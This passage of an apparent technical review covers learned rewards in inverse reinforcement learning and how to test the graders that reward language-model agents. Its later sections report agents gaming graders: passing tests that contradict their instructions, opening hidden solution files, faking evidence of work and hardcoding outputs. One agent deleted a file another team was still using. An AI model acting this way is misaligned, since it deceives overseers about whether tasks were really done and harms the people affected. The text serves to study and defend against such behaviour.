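In one study, researchers trained networks to predict the rewards in Atari games from the screen. In Seaquest, where the score changes as soon as the player earns a point, the network relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball. Hiding the score made the Seaquest predictions much noisier and left the Breakout ones unchanged.

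Michaud and colleagues also studied a small grid where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The saliency map suggested that the reward network used only the image after each move, and so couldn't be detecting whether the agent had moved onto a block that was visible before the move. They guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible, and tested this with images they made. The output was close to 1 when the grid had no block, and close to 0 when it had two blocks and the agent covered one of them.

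This reward looked badly flawed, but agents trained on it in a grid with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents also still learned to play Seaquest from the noisy reward when the score was hidden. A saliency map can show that a reward's output will change in a new environment, but not whether the best policy will change with it. To find out, the tester has to find an environment where the learned and true rewards favour different behaviour. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would then go to that object, where the true reward is 0.

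## Rewards learned from human behaviour: what one environment leaves undetermined

A designer who can't write a reward by hand can try to learn one from people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates a task, and a program searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. The program could instead learn to copy the action the expert takes in each state, but a copied policy depends on the environment where the expert acted. For example, a copy of a commuter's route stops working if a road along it closes. A reward that captures why the commuter chose that route, such as arriving early and avoiding tolls, should still lead to a good detour.

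The program has to assume how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. It can assume that the expert always acts optimally, or that the expert acts somewhat randomly but still mostly pursues reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the two standard models of a random expert and with unlimited demonstrations, the learned reward ranks every policy in the training environment exactly as the expert's true reward does. A tester who checks the reward only in the training environment may therefore find nothing wrong.

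### The same behaviour from different rewards

In a fixed environment, only the average reward for each action affects which policy is best, so STARC ignores how the reward varies between next states. If an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, demonstrations can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 11 and −9.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that a reward function can match the true reward in training and still have any average rewards at all in a new environment, wherever the transition probabilities have changed (Theorem 4.2). This holds for any true reward and any new transition probabilities.

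The simplest case is the reward for a next state that an action never led to in training. Suppose a garden robot's "forward" action never took it into the pond. The reward for landing there was always multiplied by a probability of 0, so it could be 1,000 without affecting any demonstration. If wet grass now gives the robot a 1 percent chance of sliding in, the pond adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the action's expected reward, assuming the outcomes it replaces had a reward of 0.

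The same thing can happen when both next states were common in training. Suppose the probabilities of x and y shift from 50 and 50 percent to 51 and 49. For the average to be 1 in training and −10 afterwards, the two rewards must satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.51x + 0.49y = −10

The solution is x = −549 and y = 551. The theorem's proof solves the same kind of equations for each state and action. A solution always exists because two different lists of probabilities each add up to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other.

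Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that however small a change in the dynamics is, and even if it affects only one state, the STARC distance between two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1, where the rewards rank policies in opposite orders (Theorem 53). Smaller changes require more extreme rewards. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they had presumed that nearly identical dynamics would lead to similar optimal policies, but the theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

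They illustrate this with a grid that wraps round at the edges. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right lands straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other moves work the same way. In the new environment, the agent always lands where it intends to. These two rewards, with numbers chosen to fit their description, show the effect:

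| Where the agent lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight to the left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, the average reward under both A and B is 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left, and 0 for the other two moves. On the dry floor, A rewards moving right and B rewards moving left.

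These theorems concern the worst reward that fits the data, and a real learning program might not produce it. A program built to keep rewards small would probably give the pond a reward near 0 instead of 1,000. But 0 is also a guess, and it would be a bad one if entering the pond would destroy the robot.

The theorems also cover only evidence that depends on average rewards, such as an expert's choice of actions. People can instead compare short clips of behaviour. Someone who sees the agent land straight to the right in one clip and diagonally in another can say which is better, and this distinguishes A from B. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and a known pattern of human error, such comparisons determine the reward for every transition possible in training. The pond's reward stays undetermined because clips recorded in training can't show transitions that are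 impossible there.

### New discount factors and new starting states

Rewards that explain the same demonstrations can also favour different behaviour when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from its starting state to the goal directly or through a middle state, and the expert discounts with γ = 0.9. Adding 900 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it changes the longer route's discounted return by 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. If an engineer then trains an agent on this reward, the same additions lower the longer route's return by 50 with γ = 0.95 and raise it by 50 with γ = 0.85.

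The altered reward is a case of potential-based shaping, which leaves optimal policies unchanged only at the discount factor it was built for. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in γ, however small, allows the same maximum STARC distance as a change in the dynamics, unless the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

The expert's discount factor also matters when the environment stays the same, because the program has to assume a value for it. If the program assumes 0.95 and the expert uses 0.9, the learned reward can have the wrong optimal policy even in the training environment. Nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly, and psychologists have found that people don't discount by a constant factor per step.

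A new starting state is much easier to handle. An optimal policy specifies the best action in every state, so it doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Skalse and Abate (2023) call transfer to a new starting state trivial, but they assume the program knows the expert's policy in every state. If all the demonstrations start at the robot's charger and none enters the bedroom, the program has little evidence about the bedroom, and a robot that starts there may behave badly.

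### Rewards with fewer inputs

Letting the reward depend only on the current state and action, not the next state, removes some of this freedom. The program then can't assign 1,000 to landing in the pond, because an action taken in a given state has the same reward wherever it leads. Rewards A and B are also no longer both available.

This works only if the true reward has the same form. If the designer cares whether the robot falls into the pond, a fixed reward for "forward" doesn't capture that on wet grass. The reward needs to penalise being in the pond, and the program can learn that penalty only if some demonstration gives evidence about it.

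The expert's behaviour also leaves some freedom in the reward. Suppose an action leads to a side room half the time, and this is the only way in. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 450 to the reward for that action and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for every action taken in the side room changes the action's expected return by 450 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. If the chance of entering the side room rises to 60 percent, the same adjustments lower the action's expected return by 90.

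A reward that depends only on the state leaves less room for such alterations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single expert is then enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. The designer must still be sure that the reward doesn't depend on the actions themselves, as a penalty for braking hard does.

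### Demonstrations in two environments

The side-room example suggests another remedy, which is to use demonstrations from more than one environment. Let b be the amount added to the action's reward and c the amount subtracted in the side room. The alteration does not affect the expert in the first environment if b = 0.45c, or in the second, where the chance of entering is 60 percent, if b = 0.54c. Both equations hold only if b and c are 0, so demonstrations from the two environments together rule out every alteration of this kind.

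Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check, for rewards that depend on the state and action. One expert's behaviour leaves one free number per state, so two experts leave 2|S| free numbers, where |S| is the number of states. Because both experts have the same reward, there is an equation linking these numbers for each state and action. One degree of freedom always remains, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect either expert. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant if and only if

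rank [I − γ₁T₁ᵃ, I − γ₂T₂ᵃ] = 2|S| − 1

Here T₁ᵃ and T₂ᵃ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, I is the identity matrix, and the rows for all actions are stacked vertically. The rank is the number of independent equations.

The environments don't have to look very different. On a grid of 100 squares, the condition held when the agent moved at random 20 percent of the time in one environment and 40 percent in the other. It also held when the grid stayed the same and the two experts had different discount factors.

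The leftover constant matters if the agent can end the episode early, as in the corridor with the pit. In that case, the tester should include an end state with a known reward of 0.

Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments that contain something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If the reward includes a bonus for rain, the agent's actions don't affect whether it gets the bonus, so the bonus can't be inferred from its behaviour.

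A tester usually needs to know only whether every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to an optimal policy in a particular new environment, which requires less than identifying the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every such reward does so exactly when an extra expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, which can again be checked by comparing ranks. In a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent about, four experts under different wind patterns were enough to learn a reward that produced an optimal policy under a new pattern, even though it differed from the true reward.

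These results assume that the program knows the experts' policies and, for the most part, the transition probabilities exactly. A real program has to estimate both from a limited number of observations.

### How different the environments must be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the rank test isn't enough when demonstrations are limited. Their example has two states and two actions, and the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the agent's probability of staying there by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above 0.

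Suppose β is 0.01. By a rough calculation, the expert takes that action in state 0 about 49.8 percent of the time. If the reward were the exact opposite, with −1 for each step in state 1, the expert would take it about 50.2 percent of the time. Telling the two rewards apart with 95 percent confidence would take more than 100,000 observed choices. With fewer choices, the program could easily learn the opposite reward. In a third environment, where one action lets the agent leave state 1, an agent that maximised the opposite reward would leave whenever it could and spend every other step in state 0.

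Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace exact identification with a tolerance. A learned reward is **ε-transferable** to a set of transition probabilities if, under each of them,

best true return − true return of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward ≤ ε

This is a limit on regret, measured by the expert's true reward. In this version, the return includes a bonus for varying actions, and the model of the expert includes the same bonus.

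They also replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal, and θ measures how differently these sets are oriented, apart from the constant they always share. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the reward is ε-transferable to all transition probabilities with

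ε = constant × ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times weaker. The constant also tends to be very large, so the formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the error. In tests on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and when the researchers shifted the effects of the actions.

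They also have a more encouraging result for a single expert. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and its size is limited, then a reward learned in one environment works nearly as well in any environment that is similar enough. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorem allows the reward to depend on the next state and to take extreme values, such as −549 and 551. If all rewards are between −10 and 10, shifting 1 percent of the probability from one next state to another changes an action's average reward by at most 0.2.

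### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Changing a simulator is often easy, but a skilled person's time is expensive, so it makes sense to choose the environments for demonstrations carefully. A method by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis searches for the environment where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst, and collects the next demonstration there. The rewards it learned transferred better than those learned from demonstrations in random environments, but there is no guarantee of how many demonstrations it needs.

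Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method with such a guarantee. It chooses from a fixed list of environments the one that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. Let H_P measure how much a change in each part of the reward would change the expert's behaviour in environment P, and let H_k be the sum of these measures over the k rounds of demonstrations so far. The information gain is

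g_k(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖

In words, this compares the information P offers about each part of the reward with the information already collected, and takes the largest ratio. For example, suppose past demonstrations provide 10 units of information about grass and 0.5 about gravel:

| Proposed garden | New information about grass | New information about gravel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
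| Mostly grass | 2 | 0 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| A gravel short cut | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 |

The rule selects the second garden, although the first offers more information in total. H_P depends on the true reward, which the program doesn't know, so the program has to use its current estimate. It therefore starts with a warm-up phase, cycling through the whole list until the estimate is reliable.

After the warm-up, the largest regret in any listed environment is at most of order 1/n for n demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments on the list, although a longer list can require a longer warm-up. If the reward in an unlisted environment depends on a feature whose effect can't be learned from the listed ones, such as a pond, there is an additional error that no number of demonstrations can remove.

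The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. If the expert is worse than that, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The environments must also be small enough to solve exactly.

In an experiment with 100 random mazes, active selection achieved the same result with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. But this version skipped the warm-up, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly.

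The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward. A maze may therefore help in learning the reward even if it can't be used to test whether an agent can do the task.

Sometimes the designer already knows the new environment but can't get demonstrations there. Villin and colleagues mention a 2026 paper by Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues that gives guarantees for transferring a reward from one source environment to one given target. The guarantees require the source data to cover the states and actions that matter in the target.

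### Testing on environments held out from learning

A common check on a learned reward is whether it predicts demonstrations that the program hasn't seen. If those come from the training environment, the check can't detect any of the faults described above. Rewards A and B predict the same behaviour on the slippery floor, however many demonstrations the tester sets aside. The tester has to hold out whole environments:

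1. Before learning starts, set aside some environments, including ones with different transition probabilities and ones with states that the training environments never reach.
2. Learn the reward from demonstrations in the remaining environments.
3. In each held-out environment, train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward, or solve the task exactly if it is small enough.
4. Score the resulting policy by the task metric, and compare it with the best policy anyone can find by that metric.

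The tester needs a new agent because an old one might fail because of its own habits rather than the reward, as in CoinRun. If the new agent does badly, the tester can compare returns under the learned reward, as with a hand-written one, to determine whether the reward or the agent's learning is at fault.

Villin and colleagues ran a large test of this kind. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations and tested it under 1,000 new sets of transition probabilities. They could score the policies by the true reward because the experts were simulated. With real people, the tester needs a task metric instead. The table shows the largest regret, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training list: one in which all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and one in which some were much more alike than others.

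| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learned reward, active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Learned reward, method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Learned reward, cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

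With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the expert. It carried over better than copied behaviour, which is the usual argument for learning a reward, only when the demonstrations came from several environments. A tester should therefore compare the learned reward with a policy that copies the expert. When the list of environments was evenly varied, cycling through it did nearly as well as selecting from it carefully, so variety mattered much more than selection.

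The tester can also get an early warning without a task metric by having the program learn several rewards from the same demonstrations, each time with a different random starting point or a different preference among rewards that fit equally well. If the best policies under these rewards differ in a held-out environment, the demonstrations probably don't determine what the agent should do there, and the designer should provide a demonstration in that environment or answer a question about it. Agreement between the policies is weaker evidence, because all the learned rewards might assign 0 to the pond.

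## Testing the graders that reward language-model agents

Designers who train a language model to write code or operate a computer usually get the reward from a grader (or verifier), a program or second model that checks the finished work. They seldom learn the reward from demonstrations. For code, the grader is often a set of tests that run the agent's program and compare its output with the expected output. In the simplest case, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

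A language-model agent's environment includes its files and tools, and often the grader itself. A coding agent with write access to its tests can rewrite the rule that scores it, which the agent in the corridor couldn't do. A change of environment can therefore mean a new codebase, different data, or new access to the grader's files.

A grader can err by passing wrong answers or by failing correct ones. Every accepted answer earns the same reward of 1, so accepting even one wrong answer makes the reward, strictly speaking, invalid. Failing correct answers steers the agent away from good solutions, but it does less harm as long as some correct answers pass and no wrong ones do. If every correct answer fails, the agent can earn reward only by cheating.

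### Graders that fail correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, provides good evidence of this error. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model sees the report or request and the code, but not the tests, which come from the project's own solution. To remove problems with unfair tests, three engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

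OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 problems that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't ask for.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra functions that the description didn't mention.
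- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

In one problem, the tests import a helper function whose name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another, the tests cover three reported bugs but the description covers only one.

The auditors picked problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4 percent overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, would be flawed, which is a lot for a benchmark that experts had already checked.

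Unfair tests can also reward memory, since a model that passes one may have seen the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and engineers judged 249 of those to be broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered too little, so incomplete work could pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, but AI agents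 that reviewed the same tasks gave that verdict for only 4.1 percent. A tester who relies on a model to audit a grader may therefore miss many undeserved passes.

### Known answers with altered details

The easiest way to test a grader is to run it on work whose correct verdict is already known. The tester starts with a correct answer and makes some changes that should alter the verdict and others that shouldn't, which amounts to a metamorphic test of the grader.

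*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, and the benchmark's grader shows which alterations to try. The grader compares the agent's actions with a short list of required actions written by people. Only actions that change something count, so the agent can read any number of messages. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. The grader also checks when actions happen and whether each one follows the steps it depends on.

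One of the tasks is to message each colleague the user is meeting today, ask who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes. A tester could alter a correct run like this:

| Alteration | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent reads ten more emails first | Pass |
| It words the question differently | Pass |
| It messages the colleagues in another order | Pass |
| It leaves out one colleague | Fail |
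| It messages someone with a similar name | Fail |
| It orders the cab without waiting | Fail |

Altered answers cover only the mistakes the tester thought of, so it helps to check real runs too. Froger and colleagues labelled 450 runs by hand and compared their grader with a language model that judged whole runs by itself.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of passes that were deserved | Share of correct runs that passed |
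|---|---|---|---|
| Action-by-action grader | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that about a third of the runs were correct, and that the language model alone passed about a third of the incorrect ones. The share of passes that are deserved depends on the agent as well as the grader. If the language model alone graded an agent that succeeded only 10 percent of the time, about 22 percent of the passes would be deserved. The better grader's 0.99 is based on only one or two undeserved passes, and an agent trained against that grader might produce kinds of wrong answers that the 450 runs didn't contain.

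*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader before training, which means feeding it many generated outputs to see whether it accepts any bad ones. The paper covers graders for code and for structured requests to software tools. Fuzzing catches ordinary programming mistakes in a grader, such as treating a printed success message as proof that the code works, before an agent can learn to exploit them.

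### Rerunning a solution in altered copies

Some wrong answers pass because the grader checks them against only one case. Suppose the task is to write a program that adds up a column in a data file, and the total is 4,812. A program that just prints 4,812 passes. The tester can expose it by running the program on copies of the file with different totals.

| Data file | Correct total | Program that adds the column | Program that prints 4,812 |
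|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,812 | Passes | Passes |
| Some rows deleted | 3,377 | Passes | Fails |
| All values doubled | 9,624 | Passes | Fails |
| Rows in a new order | 4,812 | Passes | Passes |

The last copy doesn't help to catch the memorised answer, because the correct total stays the same.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvLunch*, used this method during training. Their program runs a random sequence of operations on a database and shows the agent only the database and the final result. The agent has to write a query that produces that result. Since it could simply print the result it was shown, the grader runs its query in two or three hidden copies of the database. Each copy lacks 30 percent of the rows of every table with at least 20 rows, and in some tasks the numbers are also rescaled. The reward is

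R = (1 + 0.5(1 − t/T)) × min(m₁, m₂, …)

where mₖ is the agreement with the correct result in copy k, from 0 to 1, t is the number of turns the agent took, and T is the maximum. Taking the minimum means that a query scoring 1 in one copy and 0.2 in another gets credit for 0.2. An average would give it 0.6.

When Liu and colleagues trained an agent without the copies, it stopped querying the database and always wrote fixed values. Its accuracy on 208 new tasks was 16.8 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for the untrained model and 46.1 percent for an agent trained with the copies.

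The speed bonus in this formula can still give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. With T = 16, a query with 0.7 agreement after one turn earns 1.03, while a perfect query after 16 turns earns 1. That may not matter in a warm-up exercise, but a designer who wants exact answers should add the bonus only when agreement is complete.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies a similar check to reasoning problems. The model sees labelled examples and has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models listed each train's label instead, and a grader that only compared labels accepted the list. The researchers rechecked each answer on a logically equivalent version of the problem, where only a real rule still works. They found the shortcut in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), including GPT-5, but not in GPT-4o or the other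 models without such training. In controlled experiments, training with the simple grader produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter check eliminated it.

Using more copies lowers the chance that a shortcut passes by luck. A shortcut that passes each copy with probability 0.3 passes all five with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 if the copies are independent, but they seldom are. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes the same point about repeated runs of an agent, whose success rates can be multiplied only if the runs are independent. If 30 percent of shortcuts depend on the date format, which is the same in every copy, and the rest depend on the exact numbers, then each copy passes the same 30 percent, and so do all five together. Five copies that differ in different ways (missing values, new column names, another date format) are therefore a better test than fifty that differ only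 in which rows are missing.

Requiring success in every copy can also reject correct solutions. If a correct program has a 2 percent chance of timing out in each copy, it fails at least one of five about 10 percent of the time. An alteration can make the task itself meaningless, for example by deleting a customer but not their orders. Liu and colleagues deleted linked rows together and discarded any task whose correct query gave no sensible result in at least one copy. The tester should run several known correct solutions in every copy before using the copies to reject anything.

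### Searching for undeserved passes and repairing the grader

A tester can also have a model look for undeserved passes. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how common these are by telling three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models, which weren't shown the grader's code, succeeded on 409 tasks (22 percent). On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. Typically, they faked evidence that a program was running or added text that satisfied a search but had no effect. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses, so fixing one wasn't enough.

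Zeng and colleagues then automated the repair:

1. **Separate the grader.** The program runs a reference solution and notes which files it changes. From then on, the grader works in a separate sandbox that receives only those files from the agent.
2. **Attack.** A model that can read the grader's code tries to earn the reward without doing the task. Another model checks that any success really was cheating.
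3. **Repair.** A model proposes a change to the grader, the agent's workspace or the list of files the grader receives.
4. **Check the repair.** A reviewer model rejects repairs that change the task. The new grader must also accept a stored set of legitimate solutions, and a model that hasn't seen the grader must be able to solve the task.
5. **Repeat.** The next attack targets the repaired grader, for up to 15 rounds.

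A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attacked and repaired the graders on Terminal Bench. Stronger models then attacked the repaired graders. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts on 102 tasks that succeeded.

| Grader | Ordinary attempts that passed | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
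| After all rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After all rounds, repairs unchecked | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The last row shows why a tester has to measure both kinds of error. Unchecked repairs blocked the most attacks, but they also made the grader reject much more legitimate work. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a file that a new solution needed, so testing on the stored solutions alone would have missed the problem.

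Letting the weak model read the grader's code also helped. When Opus 5 could read the code, its final success rate was 63.1 percent if the weak model had also been able to read it, and 91.2 percent if not. Repeated rounds worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and making one checked repair, which left the rate at 83.3 percent.

Even so, 63.1 percent is high, and the hardened graders are still unsafe against an agent that can read their code. The results for ordinary attempts are also hard to interpret, because Zeng and colleagues judged success by reward alone. Some of the original 93.1 percent may have been undeserved, in which case part of the later drop is an improvement. Hardening interfered more with legitimate work on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary pass rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained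 an agent on the hardened graders.

### Measuring an agent's readiness to cheat

The procedures so far test the grader. Other tests use a grader with a known weakness and measure how often an agent exploits it. A low rate is evidence about the agent's behavior under those conditions, but the grader still has the weakness, and further training with it could teach the agent to exploit that weakness.

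| Test | What counts as cheating | What it can miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Shortcuts on tasks that have an honest solution |
| Hack-verifiable environments | Using a planted shortcut | Any shortcut that the tester didn't plant |
| Text gridworlds | High visible reward with a low hidden score | Safe behaviour that comes from a misunderstanding |
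| Gray Swan's tracker | Cheating in 25 private scenarios | Behaviour outside those scenarios |

**Impossible tasks.** In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written description. They either changed one expected result or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, so passing the tests meant it had cheated. For the larger problems, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original solution or an empty one could pass.

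GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the large problems with one changed result, but on 2.9 percent of the small ones. On small problems with conflicting tests, it cheated 92 percent of the time under one prompt and 1 percent under another that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On large problems with conflicting tests, letting the agents stop and call for a human reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary problems.

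So a cheating rate depends on the agent, its instructions and its access to the grader. The rate also matters when a grader fails all correct work, because the agent then faces the same choice as in ImpossibleBench.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added shortcuts to text games and automatically recorded whether agents used them. The shortcuts included a hidden solution file, a bug in the game's code, and a file containing the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one shortcut did not reliably predict its rate for others. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of trials but edited them in only 5.7 percent. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, which suggests that testing on easy tasks will underestimate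 cheating.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) used the same method on 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, and software logged any access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5 percent of runs without a warning, in 15.9 percent after a general warning not to exploit weaknesses, and in none when told to avoid solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 percent without a warning to 59.8 percent after the general warning, and was still 16.3 percent when the prompt named the forbidden folder. The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a designer usually can't name a weakness that nobody has found yet.

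The software detects only planted shortcuts, so these rates leave out any other cheating. Some of the behaviour counted in the runs without a warning may also not be cheating, depending on what the designer intended. In those runs, the notice in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had used the files and offered to redo the work without them.

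In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues to text and kept the hidden performance functions. The models received the grid and the available actions but not the goal. In the tomato-watering world, GPT-5 mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden performance function. In the boat race, it identified that it was moving back and forth between two squares but continued to do so.

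A gap between the two scores doesn't prove that a model was exploiting the reward. In the absent-supervisor world, all four models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, probably because they didn't understand the rule. If the supervisor is present half the time, an agent that ignores the supervisor will show a gap of 15 points, and the models' gaps were between 13.5 and 17.1.

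A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it. A tester therefore has to read some of the runs, including those with good scores.

Telling one Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, so the lack of a stated goal clearly mattered. Çağatan and Zhao argue that missing instructions don't explain most of the failures, because even with the instruction, that model did worse than Qwen's Thinking model did without it. But comparing different models doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from exploiting the reward.

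Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. This raised the visible reward but not the hidden score, which sometimes fell. They blame poor exploration, since the models settled on a rewarding habit before finding a safer one. Better exploration couldn't fix the problem in the absent-supervisor world, where the best way to earn the visible reward is to take the short cut while the supervisor is away.

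The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

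Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish a task. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

A model that rarely cheats on one of these tests may cheat often on another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four recent models on ImpossibleBench, where they cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, and on another test, EvilGenie, where they cheated on at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A developer choosing an agent should therefore test it with the tools, instructions and file access it will have in use.

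### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, without some other source of information about which answers are correct, a developer can't find undeserved passes by studying the training logs.

Suppose a grader accepts both a program that adds up a column of numbers and one that just prints the column's total, 4,812. Both are right if the designer only wanted the total for this file, but the second is wrong if the designer wanted a program that works on any data file. The grader gives the same verdicts in either case, so training produces the same answers, rewards and model updates. An alarm based only on a record of these will therefore go off equally often whether or not the agent is cheating.

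Two further results follow from similar reasoning:

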